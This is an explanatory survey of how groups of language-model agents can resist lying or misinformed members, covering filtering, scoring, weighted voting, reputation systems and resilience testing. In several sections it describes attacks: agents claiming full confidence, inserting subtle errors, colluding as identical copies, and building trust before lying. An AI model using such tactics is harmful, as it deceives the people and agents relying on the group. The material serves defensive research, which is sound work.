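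Lamport and colleagues also wanted to stop a few traitors from imposing a bad plan, but they didn't try to define what makes a plan bad. They argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That is reasonable for a choice between attacking and retreating, but not for questions of fact. The helmet was not recalled, so deciding that it was would be wrong even if the honest agents were evenly split.

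### Discarding extreme reports

Agents can also protect themselves without reconstructing everybody's votes. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies networks in which each agent holds a number and repeatedly averages it with its neighbours' numbers. In the basic version of the paper's method, each agent discards the *F* highest and *F* lowest values it received before averaging, where *F* is the largest number of liars it expects among its neighbours.

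Any number that survives falls within the range of the honest neighbours' numbers. If a liar's number survives near the top, the agent must have discarded *F* numbers at least as high. Those numbers and the survivor make *F* + 1, and at most *F* of them can come from liars, so at least one honest neighbour reported a number at least as high as the survivor. The same argument applies to numbers near the bottom.

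Discarding the *F* highest and *F* lowest values it receives prevents an honest agent from being pulled along by a persistent attacker, which could otherwise take over a network of averaging agents. If six honest agents start at 0, the attacker always reports 1, and *F* = 1, each honest agent receives five 0s and one 1. It discards the 1 and one of the 0s, so it stays at 0 permanently.

The filter can also discard accurate reports. If six agents believe the recall happened and the seventh has read the manufacturer's accurate statement, the six discard its report every time. LeBlanc and colleagues require the honest agents to converge on one value and to stay within the range of their starting values. This keeps the result close to the truth only if the honest agents started close to the truth, as a set of working sensors might. If they all start between 0.8 and 1 on a recall that never happened,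 they will also end in that range.

The filter also works only if agents have enough connections. Suppose eight honest agents are split into two groups of four, and each agent is linked to the three others in its group and to one agent in the other group. One group starts at 0, the other starts at 1, and every agent uses *F* = 1. An agent in the first group hears three 0s and one 1, discards the 1 and one 0, and stays at 0. Agents in the second group stay at 1 for the same reason, so the two groups never agree.

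Connectivity, a traditional measure, does not reveal this problem. It is the number of agents one would have to remove to split the network, which is four here. If agents knew about routes through the wider network, a connectivity of 2*F* + 1, or three, would be enough to withstand one liar. Agents that know only their neighbours need a stronger property, which LeBlanc and colleagues call robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. No agent in the example has more than one neighbour outside its group, so the network is only 1-robust.

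A fully connected network of seven agents is 4-robust. Of any two separate groups, the smaller has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside the group. The network isn't 5-robust, because when it is split into groups of three and four, no agent has five neighbours outside its own group. Even with this robustness, agents can't filter without limit. Each has six neighbours, so it keeps two of their reports when *F* = 2 and none when *F* = 3.

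### Scoring neighbours' answers

Written answers have no highest or lowest value to discard. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, solved this by having each agent score the answers it receives. Their protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and scores every answer it receives. For each score, the prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently and then judge the proposed answer.
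3. Among the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to *F* with the lowest scores.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and revises its own. The prompt tells it to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes that one is correct.

The agents repeat the last three steps for a set number of rounds. In one round, an agent might score its own answer 0.8 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. With *F* = 3, it discards the three lowest-scoring answers and reads its neighbours' other three. With seven agents and six rounds, the protocol requires 91 language model calls per question.

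Lee and colleagues compared this with a method from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which agents state how confident they are. Each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. An attacker can exploit this method by always claiming full confidence.

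One test used 30 common-sense questions and a fully connected network of seven agents, with four copies of GPT-5, two of the weaker GPT-4o and one attacker. The attacker claimed a confidence of 1.0 and sent answers that a weak model had given to different questions. Under Self-Anchored Consensus, average accuracy was 69.5 per cent both before and after six rounds. Under the confidence method, it fell from 69.0 to 14.3 per cent. These averages include the attacker's wrong answers, so they couldn't have exceeded about 86 per cent.

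The confidence method also failed in the other tests. The table shows the average accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after six rounds in fully connected networks:

| Questions | Strong model | Self-Anchored Consensus | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83% → 82% | 85% → 17% |
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% → 78% | 81% → 50% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Qwen3-4B | 68% → 72% | 68% → 47% |
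| Five full common-sense tests | Qwen3-4B | 53% → 56% | 53% → 38% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% → 67% | 78% → 0% |
| HMMT-25 (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 93% | 100% → 10% |

The difference between the methods is far too large to be due to chance. How well Self-Anchored Consensus preserves accuracy is less certain, because the question set used with GPT-5 was so small that each question counted for more than three percentage points. Results also varied between rounds, with the copies of GPT-5 right 67 per cent of the time after the first round, 70 per cent after the fifth and 83 per cent after the sixth. If the experiment had stopped one round earlier, the headline figure of 69.5 per cent would have been about 62.

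The GPT-5.6 Sol test had three attackers and four honest agents, and the honest agents solved every problem before they communicated. Four votes out of seven are a majority, so a vote on the first answers would have been right every time. After six rounds of Self-Anchored Consensus, the majority was right 93 per cent of the time. The protocol limited the damage from discussion, but skipping discussion would have been more accurate and used less computation. The protocol's clearest benefit was to weaker agents. On MATH-500, the two weak agents' accuracy rose from 42 to 55 per cent, while a vote without discussion could not have improved their answers.

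The attack was also crude. The attackers answered a different question, which is easy to score as wrong, while those in Abedini and colleagues' experiments argued for a wrong answer to the question asked. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of attack, and only on groups of seven and nine agents.

### A guarantee about the receiver's own scores

Lee and colleagues prove that if each agent has at most *F* unreliable neighbours and the network is (*F* + 1)-robust, every answer that survives the filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The seven-agent network is 4-robust, so it meets the robustness condition for *F* = 3. Seven agents can withstand only two liars in the generals' problem, but that problem requires the honest agents to agree, which the new guarantee doesn't promise.

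This guarantee relies on the receiver's own scores, which may be inaccurate. If six agents have believed the same false page about the helmet, each might give "recalled" 0.9 and "not recalled" 0.2. When the seventh agent correctly reports that there was no recall, the other six discard its answer, and the guarantee still holds even though all six are wrong. Lee and colleagues describe a similar failure in a single overconfident agent, which scores its neighbours' correct answers low and keeps its own wrong answer.

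The second part of their proof shows that even after every agent has filtered out up to *F* neighbours, information from at least one agent can still reach all the others, but it doesn't show that this agent is honest.

More links give more protection but take more computation, because each agent has more answers to read. Lee and colleagues so also tested a sparser design that keeps seven agents 4-robust with as few links as possible. Self-Anchored Consensus did about as well there. The confidence method still did badly, but it ended at 37.1 per cent on the 30 common-sense questions, compared with 14.3 per cent in the fully connected network, probably because the attacker could reach fewer agents directly.

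### Can one honest agent withstand six malicious ones?

Zheng and colleagues report that their confidence method works when six of seven agents are malicious, far beyond the limit in the generals' problem. The two papers reach opposite conclusions mainly because they define a malicious agent differently.

In the main version of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the "malicious" agents were copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and the honest one was GPT-4o mini. The weaker agents tried to answer correctly. Their prompt didn't tell them to lie, and it asked them to assess their confidence honestly. On the mathematics problems in the fully connected network, the seven agents were right 70 per cent of the time before they communicated. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six "malicious" ones must have been right at least 65 per cent of the time, so a plain majority vote might have done well too.

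The questions also favoured the method. Zheng and colleagues used ten for each task, picking ones on which strong models did well and weak models did badly. The mathematics questions were short word problems that an agent can check by working through them again. On these problems, the honest agent can withstand six wrong neighbours without a protocol, because it can ignore them. It can also persuade them if they recognise a correct solution.

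Honest confidence did not reliably help on another task, XSTest, which tests whether models needlessly refuse questions that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game. Average accuracy rose only from 25.7 to 30.0 per cent in the fully connected network, and fell from 17.1 to 4.3 per cent in a star with a weak model at the hub.

Zheng and colleagues got their best results from a second version, which estimates confidence from a model's internal activity instead of asking the model for it. In this test, one copy of Llama 3.1 was right on every question and six copies of the older Llama 3 were wrong on every question. In the fully connected network, all seven ended up right. But the estimator was trained on answers already marked right or wrong, which gave it information that the agents' votes don't contain. It also needs access to every model's internal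 activity. In a network whose members have different owners, an attacker could report a false reading.

These experiments don't refute the Byzantine limit, which applies to protocols that must work whatever the liars do, when recipients can't verify the reports they receive. The helmet question resembles the generals' problem in this respect, since an agent that never learned about the recall can't work out the answer by reasoning. On such a question, six confident liars would defeat the confidence method, as a single one did in most of Lee and colleagues' tests.

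### Separating workers from evaluators

Some protocols avoid persuasion between agents by giving them different jobs. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) introduces DecentLLMs, in which workers answer a question without seeing one another's answers. Evaluators then score every answer on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic. For each answer, the system combines the evaluators' scores using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all their score lists. It then chooses the answer with the best combined score. Like an ordinary median, the geometric median limits the effect of extreme scores, but it can combine scores on several criteria at once.

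In older designs, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it, so several lying leaders in a row can delay the group. DecentLLMs has no leader. In Jo and Park's simulations, it took about 221 seconds however many agents lied, while the older designs took longer as the number of lying leaders grew.

DecentLLMs chose the right answer to 71 of 100 exam questions, compared with 64 for a simulated two-thirds vote on a leader's proposal and 50 for a simulated majority vote. The simulations assumed that the leader proposed roughly the worst answer that could still win enough votes, so they overstate DecentLLMs' advantage over voting with an ordinary leader. The evaluators also included much stronger models than the workers, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, so some of the 71 correct choices may reflect those models' own ability to answer the questions.

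In a separate example with eight honest evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer when up to six lying evaluators joined, but chose the attacker's answer when a seventh did. The liars were still a minority, seven out of fifteen, but they moved the median enough to change which answer ranked first.

Honest evaluators also made mistakes in the same example, giving one wrong answer a combined score of 83.0 and one correct answer only 55.6. The attacking worker was easy to catch because it had altered numbers and inserted advertisements. Jo and Park note that a more convincing false answer would leave the honest evaluators more divided, which would give lying evaluators more influence.

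### Groups that never finish

A protocol can fail by producing a bad result or no result. Validity means that any result the group agrees on meets the stated conditions, and liveness means that the group reaches a result. A group that never decides satisfies validity but not liveness, so it is useless to someone who needs an answer.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests both properties with a game that has no right answer. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group must agree on one. In each round, every agent proposes a number with a short justification, reads the others' proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

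Only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs without an attacker ended in valid agreement. Most failures happened because the group ran out of time. Groups of four reached valid agreement 46.6 per cent of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3 per cent. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8 per cent. Berdoz and colleagues tested only these two models, both of them small, so stronger models may do much better.

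Agents found it harder to agree when their instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present, even though there were none. Qwen3-14B's success rate was 59.1 per cent with the warning and 75.4 per cent without it. Becker and colleagues had found that a warning about unreliable information had almost no side effects, but their agents had to finish with a vote after a few turns, while these agents could keep hesitating until time ran out.

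Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four attackers to groups of eight honest agents. The attackers had to send the same message to everyone, so they were weaker than the traitors in the generals' problem. They rarely caused an invalid agreement, but they often prevented any agreement. The stopping rule made this easier. With four attackers there are twelve agents, and stopping takes eight votes. If the attackers never vote to stop, the game continues until all eight honest agents vote to stop in the same round. A lower threshold would let groups finish more often, but they would also stop more often before all the honest agents held the same number.

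The runs without attackers failed because the agents had to improvise a way to agree. Every agent saw the same list of proposals, so a few lines of ordinary code that adopted the lowest number would have produced valid agreement in the first round. A developer can have ordinary code exchange and count the votes, as in the generals' protocol, and use the language models only to produce the answers.

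## How can agents learn whom to trust?

A protocol that counts every vote equally ignores how often each agent has been right. If one of the seven agents judging the helmet has a much better record than the rest, its vote should count for more.

### The best weights when accuracy is known

In 1982 Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how much more. Suppose "recalled" and "not recalled" are equally likely beforehand, and each agent is independently right with a known probability *p*. If there was a recall, the probability of a particular set of votes is the product of *p* for each agent that voted "recalled" and 1 − *p* for each agent that voted "not recalled". If there was no recall, *p* and 1 − *p* change places. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that there was a recall. Each "recalled" vote multiplies those odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each "not recalled" vote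 divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each agent's vote should have the weight

w = log(p / (1 − p)).

Choosing the side with the larger total weight gives the likelier answer for every possible set of votes, so no other rule is right more often. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, call independence the only truly restrictive assumption, since it is easy to estimate from data how common each answer is.

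An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time gets a weight of 2.20 (using natural logarithms). An agent that is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, and five of them together get 2.03. If all five vote "recalled" and the more accurate agent votes "not recalled", the result is "not recalled", which is right in 54 per cent of such cases. Because the five can never outweigh the more accurate agent, the weighted vote of all six is right 90 per cent of the time. A simple majority, with a coin toss for ties, would be right only 77 per cent of the time.

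A sixth weak agent brings the weak side's total to 2.43, enough to outvote the strong agent when all six agree. They rarely do, so the group's accuracy rises only to 90.1 per cent. A majority vote of about 40 weak agents is right as often as the strong agent.

With two possible answers, an agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer. When all the agents are equally accurate, their weights are equal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain vote is the best rule. With *K* possible answers and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the *p*/(1 − *p*) in the weight's logarithm becomes (*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*). An agent that is right 40 per cent of the time on ten-option questions therefore gets a weight of 1.79.

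### Learning from feedback

In practice, nobody knows an agent's accuracy exactly. The simplest way to estimate it is to ask the agent questions with known answers, but a short test can mislead. An agent that gets three out of three right has an observed accuracy of 100 per cent, so the formula would give it infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich instead analyse a weight equal to the observed accuracy minus one half. This agent would then get a weight of 0.5, and an agent with two right answers out of three would get 0.17. But this rule can't take full advantage of a single outstanding agent.

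Agents may also change their behaviour after the test. The weighted majority algorithm, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1989, allows for this by updating each agent's weight after every question. Each agent starts with a weight of 1, and the group gives the answer with the most total weight. Once the right answer is known, every agent that was wrong loses half its weight.

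This limits how many mistakes the group can make. Whenever the group is wrong, at least half the total weight was behind the wrong answer, and half of that disappears. The total therefore falls to three-quarters of its previous value or less. After *M* group mistakes, *n* agents have a total weight of at most *n*(3/4)ᴹ. An agent that has made *m* mistakes still has a weight of (1/2)ᵐ, which cannot exceed the total. Solving for *M* gives

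M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ n).

If one of seven agents is never wrong, the group makes at most six mistakes, no matter how many questions it answers or what the other six do. If the best agent makes 10 mistakes, the group makes at most 30.

The proof holds even if errors are correlated and most agents are dishonest, but it requires someone to reveal the right answer after each question. In the helmet example, someone would eventually have to check the register of recalls.

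### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method for estimating each agent's accuracy without knowing the correct answers. It starts with provisional answers, for instance from a majority vote, and compares each agent's answers with them to estimate its accuracy. It then weights the votes by those estimates to produce better provisional answers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. Full versions keep a probability for each answer and can estimate separate error rates for each kind of question.

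Agreement between agents can reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose three agents make independent errors and are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 74 per cent of the time (0.72 + 0.02). The first and third agree 66 per cent of the time, and the second and third 62 per cent.

An observer who knows only these three agreement rates can recover the accuracies. If an agent's accuracy is *p*, then *a* = 2*p* − 1 is 0 for an agent that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. For two independent agents, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their values of *a*. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the first agent's *a*, so that agent's *a* is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.9.

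The agreement rates would be the same if the three agents were right 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the time, so with two options the observer has to assume that the agents are mostly better than chance. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, prove that the observer doesn't need this assumption when there are three or more options, if errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

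Rozza and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on nine small language models and 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. They compared equal votes with weights based on known answers and weights based on agreement alone:

| Evidence from each model | Equal votes | Weights from known answers | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
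| How often it gave each answer in eight samples | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

Weights based on agreement worked about as well as weights based on an answer key. The best single model was right 75.0 per cent of the time, and the weighted group beat it only when each model supplied eight samples. Most of the group's advantage came from school mathematics, where that model was weak.

That model was right on 76.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions and 57.5 per cent of the mathematics problems. Another model was right on only 38.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions but 74.2 per cent of the mathematics problems. An agent's good record on one subject is therefore not necessarily a reason to trust it on another. Separate weights for each task raised the group's accuracy slightly, to 77.3 per cent.

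None of these models was trying to deceive the group. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated 12 voters, two of whom were right at most half the time. The Dawid–Skene method found the right answer six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote did. But the voters made their errors independently, as the method assumes.

### When a group errs together

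Dawid and Skene's method can go badly wrong when some agents make the same mistakes. Suppose three of seven agents are copies of one model that always give the same answer and are right 60 per cent of the time. The other four are each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of all the others. A simple majority vote is right 76 per cent of the time.

The three copies need only one more vote to win, so they are in the majority more often than the independent agents. When the agents are scored against the majority's answers, the copies appear to be right 84 per cent of the time and the independent agents 72 per cent. The log-odds formula then gives the copies a combined weight of 4.9 and the four independent agents 3.9. From then on the copies decide every answer, so they soon appear perfect. The independent agents appear to be right 56 per cent of the time, because that is how often they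 agree with the copies.

The group is right 60 per cent of the time, less often than a simple majority vote or any one of the independent agents. Someone who knew about the copies could count them as a single agent, and the best weighted vote would then be right 91 per cent of the time.

Three agents that always agree could be highly accurate or could share one source, and there is no way to tell which from their votes alone. The method assumes that errors are independent, so it treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy. Attackers could exploit this by all giving the same answers, even if those answers are wrong.

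Even knowing each agent's true error rates isn't enough when the agents' errors are correlated. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case with three judges in which a rule that assumes independence is given every judge's true error rates and still picks the wrong answer with near certainty. They also prove that adding more judges doesn't always remove such errors.

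Their alternative estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and lets that tendency depend on what the right answer is. They tested it with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on judging relevance, toxicity and summaries. It was right 90, 79 and 68 per cent of the time respectively, 7 or 8 percentage points better than weights that treated the judges as independent. The method needs many questions because it has to estimate a separate quantity for every pair of judges, and these tests used between 1,000 and 3,000.

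Modelling shared errors doesn't always help. Rozza and colleagues' models also gave the same wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent, but when the researchers modelled a shared tendency towards one wrong answer, accuracy fell slightly. Shared errors harmed accuracy less than they distorted the group's stated confidence, which averaged 99 per cent for answers that were right 77 per cent of the time.

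Testing agents on a few questions with known answers can expose a false consensus. In the example with the copies, a 50-question test would show the copies getting about 30 right and each independent agent about 40. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using a small trusted set to estimate accuracy, identify shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. For each of eight sets of factual questions, they used 100 trusted examples to choose among four rules, and the procedure picked a plain majority vote every time. Special weighting may therefore often be unnecessary, but checking this requires some known answers.

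### Credibility scores and hostile majorities

If three of five agents lie together, their votes alone can't show which side is honest. On a yes-or-no question, three liars and two honest agents can produce the same votes as two liars and three honest agents. Any rule that uses only the votes must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, report success against such majorities, using an outside judge. Each agent starts with a credibility score of, for example, 0.5. After the group answers a question, the judge gives that answer a reward *r* between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. The update is

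new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r),

where η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1 and an agent contributed 40 per cent of an answer that earned −1, its score falls from 0.5 to 0.48. The agents never see their contribution estimates. A coordinator, which the system also has to trust, uses the scores when it combines later answers.

In the main tests, two agents were honest and three were told to insert subtle errors. The agents were small models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and the judge was GPT-4o mini, a stronger model. In one set-up with Meta's model, a coordinator that used the scores reached 43 per cent accuracy on school mathematics, 20 percentage points higher than the same coordinator without them. Accuracy also rose in most other combinations, but fell by 7 points in one.

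These results are weaker evidence of resistance to liars than they may seem. Majority voting did better than credibility scoring on school mathematics, even though most agents were supposed to be adversaries. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that adversaries sometimes switched to the right answer during discussion, which a determined attacker would not do. On multiple-choice mathematics and statistics questions, credibility scoring kept accuracy near 31 per cent whether there were one or four adversaries, compared with the 25 per cent expected from random guessing among four options.

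The results depended on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a small Llama model as the judge, one group's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54 per cent. On programming tasks, even GPT-4o mini often approved code that didn't work, despite having a reference solution and tests, and the scores became unreliable. The researchers acknowledge that a judge good enough to fix this might do better by answering the questions itself.

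### Reputation passed between peers

Without a trusted judge, each agent has to rate the others from its own experience. In *Towards Group Learning* (2022), judges estimate an expert's competence from how often they expect to agree with it. If a judge is right 60 per cent of the time, an expert is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree 58 per cent of the time, so the judge greatly underrates the expert. A judge that is right only 40 per cent of the time would rate the same expert as worse than chance.

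Agents can pool their ratings to learn from each other's experience. EigenTrust, an algorithm that Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, pools ratings and gives more influence to trusted raters. Each peer divides one unit of trust among the peers that have served it well. A peer's global score is the sum of the shares others give it, each multiplied by the giver's global score. The algorithm repeats this calculation until the scores settle.

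Colluders can trap trust in such a system by rating only one another. Suppose A gives 90 per cent of its trust to B and 10 per cent to C, and B gives all of its trust to A. The colluders, C and D, give all of theirs to each other. In every round some of A's trust passes to C and none comes back, so C and D eventually hold all of it.

EigenTrust prevents this by returning part of the trust each round to a few peers that everyone trusts from the start. If A is such a peer and gets back 20 per cent each round, the scores settle at 0.47 for A, 0.34 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.08 for D, so the colluders keep less than a fifth of the trust. But the network must agree on some trusted members beforehand, which brings back part of the central authority it was meant to avoid.

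Someone who downloads a song can usually hear whether it is the right one, so file-sharing ratings contain outside evidence. The seven agents in the helmet case can't check the recall, so their ratings of one another may only reflect who agrees with whom.

### What identity checks and entry costs achieve

Ratings are of little use if one attacker can create thousands of raters. John Douceur named this the Sybil attack in a 2002 paper and showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. For example, if a network checks that members are separate by having them all solve a demanding puzzle at the same time, an attacker with ten times the computing power of an ordinary member can pass as ten members.

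Verifying identity stops one party from casting many votes, if the check covers the owner and not just the agent. It also makes a bad reputation harder to escape, because a banned owner can't simply return under a new name. Zhu and colleagues describe digital credentials that could carry an agent's identity across platforms owned by different organisations. However, verified owners can still sign false statements, and their agents may all run the same model and share its mistakes.

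An entry fee makes attackers pay for each false identity. If joining costs $100, an attacker needs $800 to outvote seven honest agents with eight false ones. The fee deters an attack worth $500 but not one worth $5,000, and it also keeps out honest agents that can't pay.

### Earning trust to spend it on one lie

Neither defence stops an agent that behaves well until it has enough trust to make a lie worthwhile. Treaster warned in *A Survey of Distributed Intrusion Detection Approaches* that, in networks of programs that alert one another to cyberattacks, a member could build up trust and then turn malicious. The attacker that gamed the warm-up questions in Abedini and colleagues' debates gained trust and exploited it within a single discussion, but an agent could also do this over months.

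The weighted majority algorithm is vulnerable to an agent that builds up trust and then lies, despite the algorithm's mistake bound. Suppose one of seven agents answers everything correctly for a long time while the other six make ten mistakes each. The six then have a combined weight of 6/1,024, and the seventh still has a weight of 1. If the seventh starts lying, it can outvote the six honest agents eight times in a row. The bound still holds because it counts all mistakes equally, even though one of those eight may matter more than all the questions the agent answered correctly.

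Fading memory gives recent behaviour more weight, so an agent that starts lying loses trust faster. With a simple average, an agent that has answered 100 questions correctly must lie 100 times before its score falls to 0.5. If each new score is instead nine-tenths of the old one, plus 0.1 when the latest answer is right, an agent with a perfect score falls below 0.5 after seven lies.

The same forgetting also lets a dishonest agent regain trust quickly. After those seven lies its score is 0.48, and one right answer brings it back to 0.53. A designer can avoid this by making scores fall faster than they rise, but then honest agents also lose a lot of trust for ordinary mistakes.

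Fading memory doesn't protect against an agent's first lie, because nobody has yet seen it behave badly. To limit the harm, a network can cap how much any agent's vote counts, or require a deposit larger than the agent could gain by lying. However, a cap loses some of the benefit of having an excellent member, and a deposit works only if someone can later establish that the agent lied.

### Paying voters to agree

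Some blockchain systems try to do without a designated judge by letting people who have put down deposits vote on the facts. UMA, one of the best-known systems, settles disputed results on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Anyone can propose a result by posting a bond, and the result stands if nobody challenges it in time. If someone challenges it and the dispute continues, people who have deposited UMA's tokens vote on it, and their votes count in proportion to their deposits. Those who vote with the majority earn a reward, and those who vote against it or don't vote lose a small part of their deposit.

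The system therefore pays voters for agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Suppose a voter is 90 per cent sure that the true answer is "no" but thinks "yes" has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Voting "yes" gives a 70 per cent chance of a reward, while voting "no" gives 30 per cent, so a voter who cares only about the reward votes "yes". Designers hope that voters will expect each other to vote truthfully, since the truth is an obvious answer to coordinate on. Voters have less reason to expect this when the question is ambiguous or one large voter has revealed its choice.

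Weighting votes by deposit removes the benefit of false identities, because splitting tokens among ten accounts creates no extra votes. It also gives rich voters more say. A token holder with a quarter of the votes cast needs just over a third of the rest to win, and other voters who expect that holder to win have a financial reason to vote the same way.

A Polymarket dispute in March 2025 raised these concerns. People had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the Trump administration before April. UMA's voters settled the market as "yes" in late March, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. According to press reports at the time, a single large holder had voted with about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes.

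Polymarket told its users that the result contradicted their expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it let the result stand. It refused refunds, saying that the market itself had not failed. The result was somewhat arguable, because the question asked whether Ukraine would "agree", and officials had announced agreement on terms in February. We can't tell from the votes whether the large holder acted in bad faith, misread the question or followed the expected majority.

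In August 2025, UMA began allowing only approved participants to propose Polymarket results. This should reduce careless or manipulative proposals, but it doesn't change how votes count once a dispute reaches the token holders.

Companies have begun to sell a similar service in which several AI models check a claim and the network pays or penalises their operators. The available accuracy figures appear to come from the vendors, and no independent evaluation of such a network seems to have been published. Research on related designs is at an early stage. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) proposes reducing trust in evaluators whose scores deviate, as an alternative to the Dawid–Skene method that needs less computation. If a network measures that deviation against the other evaluators' scores, an honest evaluator that scores correctly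 will lose trust when the others share a mistake.

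## How can resilience be measured?

A single accuracy figure can't show how well a group resists misinformation, because accuracy depends on how many members received the false material. A proper test varies that number and holds everything else fixed. These steps largely follow the design that Becker and colleagues used for their debates:

1. Choose questions with known answers, and decide in advance what counts as right, wrong and undecided.
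2. Define the threat: what the false material says, how it reaches the agents, and whether the agents that receive it are honest or trying to deceive the others.
3. Run the group with no misinformed agents, then with one, two and so on until all of them are misinformed. Draw the misinformed agents at random for each question, since the last speaker or the hub of a network has more influence than other members.
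4. At each level, put the same questions to one clean agent, to an exposure-matched vote, and to a single model with the group's computing budget.
5. Plot accuracy against the number of misinformed agents.
6. Correct or remove the false material, let the agents continue, and measure accuracy again.

The clean agent shows whether the group is worth running at all. It needs the same general instructions as the group's members. On factual questions, the instructions for debating lowered Llama-3.3's accuracy from 64 to 53 per cent even when it answered alone and had read nothing false. If the group mixes several models, the tester also has to say which one serves as the comparison, because the choice can change the result. Even with no attack, the vote that Manrique and colleagues took among 15 models beat the average model but lost to the best one.

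The exposure-matched vote separates the effect of discussion from outvoting, provided the same members receive the false material in the vote and in the discussion. The budget comparison matters because discussion uses many tokens (words or parts of words). Becker and colleagues' debates used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, while their votes among three independent answers used 900 to 4,800. The tokens used in one debate would therefore have been enough for roughly 30 independent answers, or for one model to reason much longer. That single model should receive every document the group received, including the false ones, because a developer who replaced the group with one model couldn't remove them either.

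### Reading the exposure curve

For the seven agents judging the helmet, each right 70 per cent of the time unless it always votes for the falsehood, the curve looks like this:

| Misinformed agents | Group accuracy | Accuracy lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | – | – |
| 1 | 74.4% | 13.0 points | 14.8% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 34.6 points | 39.6% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 63.4 points | 72.5% |

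These agents don't communicate, so the curve is also the exposure-matched baseline.

Accuracy lost is the drop from the clean group's score. The attack success rate is the share of questions the clean group got right that the attacked group gets wrong, here 13.0 divided by 87.4 for one misinformed agent. This calculation assumes that the honest agents vote as they did in the clean run, but in a real test they answer again, and some answers change by chance. If all questions were equally hard, the clean group would, on a second run, get wrong 12.6 per cent of the questions it first got right, which would look like a successful attack. Testers should measure this background rate by running the clean group twice.

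A group of seven becomes less accurate than one clean agent, which is right 70 per cent of the time, once two of its members are misinformed. The group is right 74.4 per cent of the time with one misinformed member and 52.8 per cent with two. A group of 21 reaches this threshold at five misinformed members, when its accuracy drops from 77.5 to 66 per cent. The threshold is probably the most useful single figure for a developer choosing between a group and one agent, but it doesn't show how steeply accuracy falls beyond it.

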